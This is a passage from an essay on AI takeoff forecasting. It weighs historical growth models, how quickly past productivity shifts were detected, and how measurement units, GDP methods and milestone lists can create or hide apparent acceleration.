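Christiano accepted Garfinkel's main point about the data from 1 to 1500 and said it removed one of the observations supporting the accelerating curve. He didn't think it supported the step model, because the idea of separate agricultural and industrial revolutions comes from the same sort of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects, and a model with three exponentials has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better whether or not it is true. (Hanson's own comparison has this weakness, since his models have an average error of less than 2%, against 10% for his best hyperbola, but have far more parameters to adjust.) Christiano added that growth plainly accelerated after 1500, the one period with decent data.

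He distrusted the radiocarbon record for a different reason. When people change how they live, they change what they leave in the ground, so the number of finds can jump even if the population does not. He had also fitted curves to simulated data from models in which growth accelerates smoothly, with some noise. Two unrelated exponentials often matched a single run quite well, so a kink in one region's record could be due to chance.

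Garfinkel answered that the years after 1500 can't settle the question, because a transition that takes several centuries also looks like steady acceleration while it lasts. Hanson's preferred model, in which growth rises smoothly from 1800 to 2230, supports him. The slowdown since the 1960s is as much a problem for that model as for Roodman's, and Christiano acknowledged that it fits the curve poorly.

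The remaining question was which story is more plausible before looking at the data. Garfinkel thought farming and industrial economies differ too deeply to be described by one equation. In farming economies, energy came from plants and muscle, goods moved at the speed of wind and animals, and hardly anyone did organised research. Christiano replied that a long list of causes points to gradual change, unless something made them all change together. He found a jump more plausible for the start of farming, when food that people grew overtook food that they found. Garfinkel thought the industrial causes were also linked. He mentioned the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that trade raised English wages, and that high wages combined with cheap coal made it worth inventing machines to save labour.

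Roodman conceded more. He called the radiocarbon work his favourite part of the essay and agreed that growth may well accelerate in episodes. He had built his model partly to test whether the revolutions could be explained as noise around a smooth curve, and found that the Industrial Revolution could not. But he pointed out that episodic growth doesn't imply a calmer future. If Hanson is right and the economy doubles within weeks in the next growth mode, the mode after that could follow within days.

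Later archaeology hasn't shown which of the two readings is right. Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* predicts that growth rose smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. It cites finds that make old revolutions look gradual, including a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later villages. These finds count against a sudden leap in human behaviour 50,000 years ago, but a single accelerating curve would produce gradual change too. The finds also fit poorly with Hanson's earlier model, in which the main part of the change from foraging to farming takes only about 2,400 years.

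Productivity data put the changes in growth at different dates. Philippon (2023) finds in *Additive Growth* that total factor productivity rises by constant amounts for long periods, and that these amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On this account, the changes around 1830 and 1930 both fall within the period that Hanson's preferred model treats as a single transition, and the one around 1650 came well before it.

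### What each reading predicts next

The readings differ on the next change and on how fast world output should be growing now. The last column gives the growth rate each implies for 2026.

| Reading | Next change | Growth after it | Implied growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modes, preferred model | Overdue since 1996, or 2072 with brains | Doubling every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | About 5.7% and rising |
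| Modes, simple sum | 2032 or 2066, or 2162 with brains | Doubling every three weeks to four years | A steady 4.6% |
| One curve (Roodman) | Under way, with infinity around 2047 | No fixed rate | Nearly 9% and rising fast |
| A single transition (Garfinkel) | None implied | Today's rate or lower | Steady or slowing |

World output has grown at about 3% a year since 1900. Apart from the 2021 rebound from the pandemic, recent growth has not been close to 6%, let alone 9%. The two readings in which growth is still accelerating therefore fit the recent figures worst. The simple sum gives a rate that is somewhat too high, and the single transition fits.

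Forecasters who trust none of these models can still use the historical record. Davidson describes an "ignorance perspective", which holds that growth has risen greatly over history, nobody fully understands why, and explosive growth therefore deserves some probability. Christiano similarly thinks that accelerations come at random, at intervals that depend on how fast the economy is already growing. As a rule of thumb, he would allow a significant chance of one during each doubling of output, which now takes about two decades. He also thinks that several decades of stagnation should lower the estimate, and he summed up the lesson of history as "maybe, maybe not". Roodman would combine the different readings of history. Even a small weight on the accelerating curve makes extreme outcomes much more likely than a conventional forecast allows.

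How much warning world output would give also depends on the choice of reading. On Roodman's curve, the growth rate climbs through every intermediate value, so total output is a useful indicator, and each year of ordinary growth is evidence against a date as early as 2047. Hanson says in *The Growth Groove Game* that past transitions between growth modes took much less than one doubling time of the old mode and more than one of the new. For the next transition, this would mean anything between a couple of weeks and 15 years. If the modes are simply added together, the growth rate stays flat until the new mode is already large. A forecaster would therefore see steady growth of 3% whether such a change was close or no further change was coming.

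## Whether earlier speed-ups showed in the records of their time

Past changes in growth can show how much warning a series provides, but only if we separate what the figures show now from what anyone could have known then. Historians reconstructed nearly all the long series much later, knowing how things had turned out. The best evidence on whether people could detect a change at the time comes from two modest changes in American productivity growth, in the 1970s and 1990s, which economists could follow in official statistics as they happened.

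### The doubling test since the Stone Age

Christiano's test is whether output doubles within 4n years before it first doubles within n years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looks for past exceptions in estimates of world output. For each date, the researchers worked out how long the latest doubling had taken and looked for an earlier one that took no more than four times as long. They found two exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BCE without having previously doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, around the beginning of farming, with no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less.

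The estimates come mostly from De Long (1998), *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, and the early ones are far apart in time. One is for 300,000 BCE and the next is for 25,000 BCE, with output 3.4 times as high. Output could have doubled within 20,000 years in that gap and then stagnated without changing either figure. AI Impacts considers such a doubling unlikely because, at the growth rate just before 10,000 BCE, output would have taken about 45,000 years to double. But that rate covers only the period from 25,000 to 10,000 BCE, and the gap before it is 275,000 years long.

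The exception from 4000 to 3000 BCE also depends on small differences. By De Long's figures, output grew 1.79-fold in the previous 4,000 years. If his figure for 8000 BCE is 11% too high, output doubled over that period and the exception disappears. The error could easily be larger, since De Long notes that one authority puts the population around 5000 BCE at about eight times the usual estimate. However, a small correction would only move the sudden change to an earlier date. Output more than quadrupled between 10,000 and 3000 BCE, so at least one doubling broke the pattern unless a burst of growth is hidden in the early gaps.

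The doubling test tolerates up to a fourfold jump in the speed of growth from one doubling to the next, and the Industrial Revolution stayed within that limit. The doublings listed in *Hyperbolic growth* took 1,000, 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, so none took less than a third as long as the one before. De Long's preferred series doubles between 1650 and 1800 and again between 1800 and 1850, which is also about a threefold speed-up. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) mentions a very crude plot of output against doubling time in which the revolution is almost exactly on trend. Nineteenth-century growth did depart from the predictions of Roodman's model, but comparing each figure with a specific curve, as that model does, is a stricter test.

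The years after 1300 are nearly a third exception. Output doubled within 300 years, after 1,200 years in which it had not. They fall short only because output had also doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200, before falling back. An observer with these figures in 1550 would have seen the fastest doubling so far, partly because it started from a low point. In a coarse series, a recovery can therefore look like a new era.

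### When English growth began

England has better records than the world as a whole, but historians have repeatedly changed their minds about when its growth began. The traditional account had growth starting with the Industrial Revolution, and for years the standard estimates came from the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole. In 1982, Harley's *British Industrialization Before 1841* presented new production indices in which industry grew about a third more slowly in the decades around 1800 than in existing estimates. Slower growth to a known level implies a higher starting point, and Harley put mid-eighteenth-century industrial output at nearly twice the earlier figure. Some of the growth credited to the Industrial Revolution must therefore have happened before it.

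Nicholas Crafts revised the national figures in the same direction. In the resulting Crafts–Harley estimates, output grew by about 0.7% a year from 1700 to 1760, 1.0% from 1760 to 1801 and 1.9% from 1801 to 1831. His later update, *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution*, finds that productivity growth was very slow to accelerate and reached its first peak only in the third quarter of the nineteenth century.

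Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, move the start back to 1600. They infer productivity from wages and population, which are among the best-recorded series for the period. On a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less than the one before, so wages fall as population rises. In logarithms,

wage = constant + productivity − α × population,

where α measures how strongly extra workers lower wages. To estimate α, the economists use the Black Death, which suddenly reduced the population. They also estimate it from a fuller model in which population responds to wages, with similar results. Once they know α, they can attribute to productivity any change in wages that population does not explain.

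From 1300 to 1450, repeated plagues halved the population and wages rose. Over the next 150 years, the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, which suggests little productivity growth in between. Wages then began to rise above the level that the earlier relationship between wages and population implied. Productivity growth is estimated at zero before 1600, 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. At the latter two rates, productivity would double in about 350 and 140 years, respectively.

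The size of the second change depends on how the model treats land. Coal and steam provided energy that had previously come from fields and forests, so land became less important to production. Ignoring this makes the 1810 break much larger. Even with hindsight, economists using different methods disagree by centuries about when growth began. A series by the economic historian Gregory Clark shows English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. A third series, for output per person, rises slowly from 1270 onwards.

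### What people could have noticed at the time

Nobody in eighteenth-century England published annual national accounts, and Britain held its first census only in 1801. But suppose an observer had known national output exactly each year, and harvests moved its growth by 3 percentage points in a typical year. By the detection formula, the observer would have needed 400 years to detect the rise in growth from 0.7% to 1.0% after 1760. Detecting the rise from 1.0% to 1.9% after 1801 would have taken about 44 years, until the mid-1840s.

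Wages were easier to observe but would have misled people about productivity twice. They rose for about 150 years after 1300 because plague had made workers scarce, although productivity did not grow. In the eighteenth century, rapid population growth kept wages flat while productivity grew. An observer would have needed population figures to correct either mistake.

Figures for a single industry could have revealed the change much sooner. If cotton made up 1% of national output and its growth rose from 1% to 7% a year, national growth would initially have risen by only 0.06 percentage points. But even if cotton's growth varied by 10 points from year to year, someone following the industry could have detected the change in about 11 years. Customs officers already recorded a suitable indicator, imports of raw cotton.

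Historians who combine industries into a total have to decide how much weight to give cotton, a question that matters for work such as Harley and Crafts's *Cotton Textiles and Industrial Output Growth During the Industrial revolution* (1995). If cotton grows by 7% a year and other industries by 1%, industrial growth is 1.3% when cotton has a weight of 5% and 1.9% when it has a weight of 15%. Changing the weight alone can therefore raise the estimate by nearly half.

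Industry as a whole came to grow much faster than agriculture, but the gap developed slowly. In the Crafts–Harley figures, both grew by about 0.6% a year from 1700 to 1760. Over the following century, industry averaged 2.2% a year and agriculture 1.0%.

The speed-up would have appeared last in world output. De Long's preferred estimates put growth at 0.6% a year from 1750 to 1800 and 1.4% from 1800 to 1850, but the later rate includes his allowance for new kinds of goods. Without it, growth was only about 0.75% a year from 1800 to 1850, 1.1% from 1850 to 1875 and 2.0% from 1875 to 1900. On these figures, an observer would probably have had to wait until the second half of the nineteenth century to see the speed-up.

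### The American slowdown of the 1970s

Modern statistics reveal a change in growth sooner, but still with a delay. In American business outside farming, output per hour grew by about 3% a year up to the mid-1960s and by about 1.5% a year in the 1970s. Economists now date the slowdown to around 1973. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates that forecasters published at the time. In 1970, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated long-run productivity growth at 2.8% a year. It lowered the estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979, so it took about six years to recognise the full slowdown. Academic economists began to agree on it only in the late 1970s.

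This delay isn't surprising, since the shift was about as large as the standard deviation of yearly growth. The detection formula gives four years for a shift of that size, even for an observer who knows the old rate exactly. Kahn and Rich write in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* that many economists believe policymakers meanwhile overestimated how fast the economy could grow and kept interest rates too low, and that this contributed to double-digit inflation.

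Edge and colleagues find that published estimates moved roughly as if forecasters were following a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate).

This rule is a Kalman filter, a standard method for separating a changing trend from noise. A larger λ makes the estimate respond more strongly to the latest year. With λ at 0.115, their main value, the rule closes half the gap to a new growth rate in just under six years. Nearly doubling λ to 0.219 halves that time but makes the estimate less stable. With the data then available, the faster rule put trend growth at 2.8% in January 1974 and 1.3% a year later, long before the Council's estimate fell that far. But it had also dropped from 2.4% to 1.9% in 1971, then risen to 2.8% by 1973. A forecaster using it would have announced a slowdown two years too early, withdrawn the claim, and then announced it again.

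### The speed-up of the 1990s

Productivity growth returned to nearly 3% in the second half of the 1990s, and economists now usually date the change to the middle of the decade. The table gives estimates, in per cent, of long-run productivity growth made early in each year. The bottom two rows use the slower rule, with λ = 0.115.

| Source of the estimate | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
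| Congressional Budget Office | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters, average | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Rule, using data published at the time | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Rule, using data as revised by 2004 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Forecasters barely reacted to the speed-up in productivity growth until 1999, then raised their estimates sharply in 2000, four or five years after it began. They had been working with poor data. In early 1997 the official data showed productivity growing more slowly than before. The government first reported productivity growth of 0.7% for 1996, but by January 1999 it had raised the figure to 2.5%.

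Late in 1999 the government also changed how it measured output. The new methods added about 0.4 percentage points a year to output growth from 1987 to 1994, but only 0.2 points from 1995 to 1998. This raised estimates of long-run growth but made the acceleration slightly smaller. Asked in a special survey question, professional forecasters said the revisions had raised their long-run estimates by about 0.2 points, more than a quarter of the 0.7-point jump in their average between early 1999 and early 2000.

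Edge and colleagues attribute the delay largely to these data, but their results suggest that better figures wouldn't have helped a cautious forecaster much. With the data as revised by 2004, the slower rule's estimate rises by only 0.2 points between 1995 and 2000. The revisions explain why estimates jumped when they did, but much of the delay came from noise that even perfect data would have contained.

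### Combining several series

A forecaster can get more information about the same years from other series that should share the trend. *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003) combines output per hour with pay per hour and consumption per hour worked. In standard growth theory, all three grow at the same rate in the long run, although they fluctuate for different reasons. The paper's model assumes that the common trend is either fast or slow at any time, and calculates the probability of each. It also uses hours of work to separate the trend from booms and recessions. Together, the three series could establish that the trend had changed state, which productivity data alone could not.

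According to the 2003 paper, this method would have detected the speed-up within one quarter, but detection took longer in a later test by Kahn and Rich. They gave the model the data available each August from 1993 onwards and found a preliminary sign within a year of the change and a conclusive one within two. The profession as a whole took much longer, accepting the change only when productivity stayed strong through the 2001 recession.

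The model had an advantage that forecasters may lack in the next transition. By the 1990s the data already contained a long period of growth near 3% and another near 1.5%, so the model only had to estimate which of the two was under way. It would have been less useful in 1973, when the post-war record contained no long slow period, and it has no state for growth of 20% a year.

The model also gave a warning in 2005, when pay growth appeared to weaken. For about a year it gave a higher probability of a return to slow growth. Then the government revised its pay figures upwards, and by November 2006 the model put that probability below 5%. Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm". But productivity growth did slow after the mid-2000s, and Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella, in *Following the Trend*, find evidence that long-run output growth in the United States declined before the 2008–09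 recession. So the warning may have been correct, or only slightly early, and the low probability in 2006 may have been wrong. Forecasters who judge an indicator by its false alarms may need many years to identify them.

Share prices were less useful. When Kahn and Rich added the stock market to their model, its probabilities became more volatile, even in hindsight. This counts against using a broad share index to date a change in productivity growth. It is weaker evidence against Kokotajlo's preference for the market value of AI companies, because that value depends more directly on AI.

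### Where each change would have appeared first

The 1990s rebound in productivity growth was clearer in the computer industry than in the economy as a whole. Nordhaus (2002) writes that astonishing productivity growth in information technology and communications clearly explained part of the rebound. The economist Robert Gordon argued that, after corrections for the business cycle and changes in measurement, productivity growth had not rebounded anywhere else. Another economist, Kevin Stiroh, found that the gains had spread to industries that invested in the new equipment. Observers could therefore agree that one sector was growing unusually fast and still disagree about whether the whole economy had changed.

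| Change | Where it would probably have appeared first | False alarms there |
|---|---|---|
| Start of farming | Population of a single region | Foragers who multiplied just as fast without farming |
| English productivity growth after 1600 | Wages and population together | Few if both are accurate; after the Black Death, wages alone rose without it |
| Industrial growth after 1760 | Single industries such as cotton | Other trades that boomed and then levelled off |
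| American slowdown of the 1970s | National productivity, pay and consumption together | Short dips such as the one in 1971 |
| American speed-up of the 1990s | Computer and communications industries | Decades of rapid progress in computing without faster total growth |

Sector data help most when a change begins in one part of the economy. In their simulations, Edge and colleagues treat the 1990s speed-up as concentrated in the production of investment goods, such as computers, but the 1970s slowdown as common to investment and consumer goods. If that is right, data from any single sector would have given little warning of the slowdown, and someone watching dozens of sectors would mostly have seen false alarms. AI's effects seem more likely to begin in a few industries, which favours sector data, but forecasters will still need a second series to tell whether the growth is spreading.

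## How the unit of measurement can create or hide a speed-up

Comparing several series doesn't help if they all use a misleading unit, so forecasters also have to check whether an apparent change in growth is real or results from the choice of unit.

In chess, whether progress appears to speed up depends on the scale used to measure it. In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Suppose a program starts 400 points behind a human champion and gains 100 points a year. Its rating rises linearly, while its odds against the champion grow exponentially, by 78% a year. Its expected score starts at 9% and rises by 6 percentage points in the first year, 14 in the fourth and 6 in the eighth. Progress measured by match results therefore speeds up and then slows down, even though the rating gain is the same every year.

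When a forecaster converts a quantity y into another unit f(y), the yearly gains convert as

gain in f(y) ≈ slope of f at y × gain in y.

Converting an indicator y to another unit, f(y), keeps steady growth steady if f is a fixed power. Squaring a series, for instance, doubles every continuous growth rate. Most other conversions can turn steady growth into acceleration or remove an existing acceleration. A change of unit is much less likely to create or hide a sudden break than a gradual acceleration. If the yearly gain in y suddenly doubles, the gain in f(y) doubles too, because the slope of f is nearly the same just before and just after the break. A scale can make smooth progress look like a jump only if it has a step or a very steep stretch.

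### Why evolution looks faster over short spans

Biologists calculate an evolutionary rate by dividing the change in a trait by the time it took. *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* (Harmon, Pennell and colleagues, 2021) reviews rates for DNA, body traits and the formation of new species. In all three, the highest rates come from the shortest intervals. Harmon and colleagues treat this pattern mainly as an artefact rather than a sign that evolution is speeding up, because short intervals between ancient fossils give high rates too, not just recent ones.

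In 2024, O'Meara and Beaulieu, in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, proposed a simple cause. Every measurement contains some error, for instance because one fossil may not be typical of its species. The rate that a biologist calculates is therefore

observed rate = |true change + error| / elapsed time.

True change usually grows with elapsed time, but the error in measuring it does not. If a trait really changes by 1% per million years and the error adds 2% to the measured change, the observed rate is 1.2% per million years over ten million years, 3% over one million years and 21% over 100,000 years. The observed rate rises along a hyperbola as the interval shrinks, even though the true rate is constant.

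To separate error from evolution, the two biologists fitted the equation

rate = h/t + m × t + b,

where t is elapsed time. The term h/t is what a fixed error would produce, b is a constant rate, and m lets the rate vary with the length of the interval. They used five data sets, covering DNA, body size, new species and extinctions. The best fit had a positive h in all five, and h/t made up much of the rate at short intervals.

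They then ran a randomisation test. They multiplied each rate by its interval to recover the amount of change and shuffled these amounts, so that one summer's change in water fleas might be paired with the 98 million years between two dinosaurs. Then they divided the shuffled amounts by the original intervals and fitted the equation again. In the largest data set, with 5,886 observations of body size, the equation explained 86.9% of the variation in the real rates when fitted to the real data and 85.6% when fitted to shuffled data. Nearly all of the apparent pattern therefore comes from dividing by time. For the DNA rates, the equation fitted to shuffled data explained noticeably less of the variation, so more of that pattern may be real.

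The test shows that a falling curve needs no link between change and time, but it can't show that measurement error is what breaks the link. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, argue that such curves are nearly inevitable even with perfect data. On logarithmic scales,

slope of rate against time = slope of change against time − 1.

If change is proportional to time, then on log-log axes the rate of change has a slope of 0 against the interval and the amount of change has a slope of 1. If a trait wanders at random, the typical change grows with the square root of time, and the rate has a slope of −1/2. If the amount of change doesn't depend on the interval, the rate has a slope of −1. A rate that rises with the interval would require change to accumulate faster and faster. A trait that grows in dry years and shrinks in wet ones will show high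 rates over short spans. Those rates are real, but the changes mostly cancel in the long run. De Lisle and Svensson found that rates fell with the interval even for changes within a single generation of fish, too short a time for evolution between generations.

O'Meara and Beaulieu recommend plotting the amount of change against time, not rates. They also suggest comparing intervals of equal length, and cite a study of bird extinctions that used 100-year windows and, contrary to expectation, did not find the highest rate at present. They trust their own fitted equation less, because fitting it to noisy simulated data sometimes produced a trend when the true rate was constant.

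Long records of world output also mix long and short intervals. If errors change the ratio of two output estimates by 10%, the growth rate between them is wrong by 0.01 percentage points a year over 1,000 years, but by about 1 point over ten years. Errors push biologists' rates upwards because biologists usually discard the direction of a change. Growth rates can be negative, so errors make them vary more without raising their average. But errors do raise the highest values, so a forecaster who compares the fastest growth in each era will tend to find the highest rate in the era with the shortest intervals.

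### Whether human brains grew in jumps

The argument from human evolution for a fast takeoff is stronger if the human brain grew suddenly. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest hominins (the human branch of the ape family) had brains of about 350 ml, and *Homo sapiens* averaged 1,499 ml in the late Palaeolithic. Brain volume therefore doubled about twice in seven million years, which is ten times the pace that Hanson uses for the largest animal brains.

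In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested whether this growth happened within species or between them. They assembled brain sizes for 285 fossils and split each fossil's date into the average date of its species and the fossil's distance from that average. Brain size would depend on the species average if brains had grown only in jumps when new species appeared, and on the distance from it if they had grown within species. After allowing for body size and how closely the species were related, they found a clear effect of time within species and none between them. For the 184 fossils with no estimate of body mass, they drew plausible values at random. The result held when they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different body masses, dates and family trees.

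They also found that brain size increased faster within later species. They worked with logarithms of brain size, so the speed-up isn't just an effect of counting in millilitres, where the same percentage growth adds more to a larger brain. But later species such as the Neanderthals, who have the steepest trend, also cover shorter spans of time than *Homo erectus* does. Noise alone wouldn't make all their trends point upwards, but real swings in size would have had less time to cancel out, which could make the trends steeper.

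How much growth counts as "within species" also depends on where researchers draw the line between species. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, cite an earlier analysis by Andrew Du and colleagues, who attribute 64% to 88% of the growth in brain size to change within lineages, depending on how many species are counted. In that analysis, the trend looks gradual at a coarse scale but episodic at a finer one. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, grouped fossils into 100,000-year periods and found four phases. Brain size was fairly stable until two million years ago, grew for half a million years, was stable again until about 700,000 years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago.

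Some researchers reject the view that the change was gradual. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* describes frequent stasis, both within regions and across the Old World, and finds the pattern too uneven to be explained by a process within species. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (2026) measures the three-dimensional shape of the skull and finds that random drift and stasis fit the data best, with little sign of steady selection. Because shape and volume are different measures, both findings could be right.

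The fossils support Christiano's expectation that weaker versions come first, at least for brain size. But brain size was a poor guide to human power. Farming and industry came after the brain had stopped growing, and average brain volume has since fallen slightly. Someone tracking brain size would have missed the two largest known increases in economic growth.

### Lists of milestones

The inventor Ray Kurzweil counts major events instead of measuring brain size or output. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as evidence that change has been accelerating for billions of years.

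The chart's design makes such a line likely. The gap after an event can't be longer than the time from that event to the present, so no point can lie above the diagonal. If every gap is also at least a tenth of that time, the points fall within a band one factor of ten wide. The chart covers about nine or ten such factors, so any band that narrow will look like a line.

Second, people know more about recent events and choose more of them. Suppose a historian picks three events from each tenfold span, such as 10,000 to 1,000 years ago and 1,000 to 100 years ago, and that they are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis. Each gap between events is then 54% of the time from its earlier event to the present, and the line is straight. Important events could still have happened at a constant rate, with the historian leaving out most of the old ones.

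When critics charged that Kurzweil had chosen convenient events, he combined 15 lists from other people and got the same line. This removes his personal bias, but everyone who wrote those lists was looking back from the same period. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, added in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that the gaps between events on such a chart always shrink to nothing at the date the chart is drawn. A scholar in 1500 could have made the same chart and concluded that the great change was due in 1500.

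Theodore Modis, a physicist who had compiled some of the lists, drew the opposite conclusion from similar data. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he fitted both an exponential curve and an S-shaped logistic curve to 13 sets of milestones. He preferred the logistic, on which the rate of change had already peaked. He later accused Kurzweil of mistaking the early part of an S-curve for an exponential, and of seeing a "knee", a point where exponential growth suddenly speeds up. An exponential curve has no such point, and where the knee appears to be depends on the scale of the vertical axis.

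Modis is right about the knee, but his logistic curve relies on the same kind of milestone list. The curve also implies that the universe is about halfway through its life, and a list of memorable events is too little evidence to support that. In 2021 he offered a better test. The exponential trend predicted about five milestones as important as the transistor or the internet in the previous 20 years, but he counted none. However, people often need decades to recognise an event's importance, so a low count for the latest 20 years is weak evidence of a slowdown. The same delay makes the newest entries on a milestone list the least reliable, so these lists can't provide early warning.

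### The price of light

Official economic statistics can instead hide acceleration. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so if the index misses an improvement in quality, measured output will grow too slowly. Nordhaus tested this in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996) by tracking the price of light itself instead of the prices of candles, lamp oil and electricity. To fill gaps in the record, he burned sesame oil in a Roman lamp and measured its brightness.

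Lumens measure a lamp's light output, and an old 75-watt bulb produces roughly 1,000 lumen-hours in an hour. Nordhaus estimates that a worker in ancient Babylon had to work more than 40 hours to buy that much light, compared with a little over five hours in 1800 and less than half a second in 1992. The working time needed to buy this light therefore halved about every 1,200 years before 1800 and about every 12 years afterwards. Conventional price indices largely missed this change. Nordhaus found that they overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of roughly a thousand between 1800 and 1992, or about 3.6% a year.

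Light is a small part of spending. If it makes up 1% of the total, an error of 3.6% a year lowers measured output growth by less than 0.04 percentage points. Nordhaus also estimated how many other goods had changed as radically, and concluded that real wages could have grown several times as much as official figures imply. That estimate depends on judgement about goods whose quality is much harder to measure than brightness.

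A speed-up is still visible when growth is measured with a constant error. If statisticians understate growth by one percentage point every year, their estimates of the level of output will be wrong, but any change in growth will appear at the right date. The error hides an acceleration only if it grows, as it might if AI improved many products in ways that price indices can't capture.

### When a good becomes almost free

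Even if quality is measured perfectly, real GDP can hide growth. It adds up different goods at their prices, so a good that becomes almost free counts for almost nothing, however much of it people use. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described this problem in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021).

Suppose an economy produces 99 units of food and one unit of computing, all at $1 each. Over 20 years, food stays the same, while the quantity of computing grows a thousandfold and its price falls to a tenth of a cent per unit. People still spend $99 on food and $1 on computing. Measured growth in real output depends on which prices statisticians use.

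| Prices used | Real output after 20 years, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Those at the start | 11 times as high |
| Those at the end | 1% higher |
| Updated continuously | 7% higher |

The last method, chaining, weights each good's growth by its current share of spending. The United States has used a form of it since 1996. Computing grows by 35% a year, continuously compounded, but with a 1% share of spending it adds only 0.35 percentage points to total growth. The computing boom is therefore hard to see in the chained series, although it would dominate the whole series at first-year prices.

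Wentworth concludes that GDP growth mostly reflects the goods that technology has *not* revolutionised. This is a fair description of the arithmetic, but there is also a good reason to give the revolutionised goods a low weight. People in the example could have bought more computing instead of food and chose not to, so the thousandth unit of computing can't be worth as much to them as the first. Chained output is a reasonable measure of what extra goods are worth at the margin, but a poor measure of what a society has become able to do, which is what matters to someone worried about control of AI.

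GDP could still show an AI boom. If cheap computing helps farmers grow more food, the extra food counts towards GDP at full weight. An AI that runs factories and builds power stations would therefore show up in GDP, even though one that writes unlimited text might barely do so.

### Goods that did not exist before

A new product has no earlier price to compare with. Suppose a company sells a new drug for $100, and patients would pay up to $10,000 for it. Each patient buys $100 less of other things, so total spending is unchanged and statisticians record little or no growth, although every patient is better off by the equivalent of $9,900. Real output counts later increases in the drug's sales, but it never counts most of the benefit from the drug's arrival.

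In a 2025 essay, the economist Philip Trammell argued that if AI automated all work and also produced a stream of new goods, the effect on measured growth would be ambiguous. Automation would make existing goods far more plentiful, which should raise growth. But people may tire of those goods and spend their money on newer ones, and the goods growing fastest in quantity would then count for less in the total. Measured growth could therefore stay ordinary while people's lives changed very quickly.

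This weakens a test that several earlier arguments relied on. If world output doubled in four years, something extraordinary would almost certainly have happened, but if it kept growing at 3%, that would be evidence against a boom in factories, food and energy and much weaker evidence against rapid change in the kinds of things people can make. Forecasters can partly make up for this by tracking physical quantities such as electricity use, which don't depend on a price index. However, these can miss efficiency gains, since a more efficient data centre can do more work with the same electricity.

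### Ten large jumps in technology

Whether a technology appears to jump also depends on which of its features someone measures. AI Impacts looked for sudden progress in 37 historical trends, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports the results. The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. At every new record they estimated the previous trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated

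size of jump = (new progress / previous yearly progress) − years since the last record.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stands at 600 and has been rising by two a year. Five years later it reaches 800, an increase that would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if one of its researchers judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. Ten events met both conditions, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile.

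When a jump is measured in years of earlier progress, its size can depend greatly on whether the earlier trend is treated as a straight line or an exponential. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That jump equals roughly 5,600 years of progress on an exponential trend and three million years on a straight line. It is huge either way, but its size in years means little. AI Impacts also looked at the cost of a given explosive effect and found no clear improvement, although its estimates are very uncertain.

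Other cases are less robust. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential or linear trend in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The hyperbola was no better as a forecast, since it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a larger ship. The first transatlantic telegraph greatly sped up short messages, which had taken more than a week by sea. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

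Several jumps happened because a new technology had to pass a threshold before it could enter the record. Aircraft became steadily faster after 1903, but they couldn't enter the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly far enough. By then aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the best liners. The same happened with missiles in 1957. In both cases, someone who had plotted the new technology's speed and range separately could have seen the jump coming, because both were rising before it could compete.

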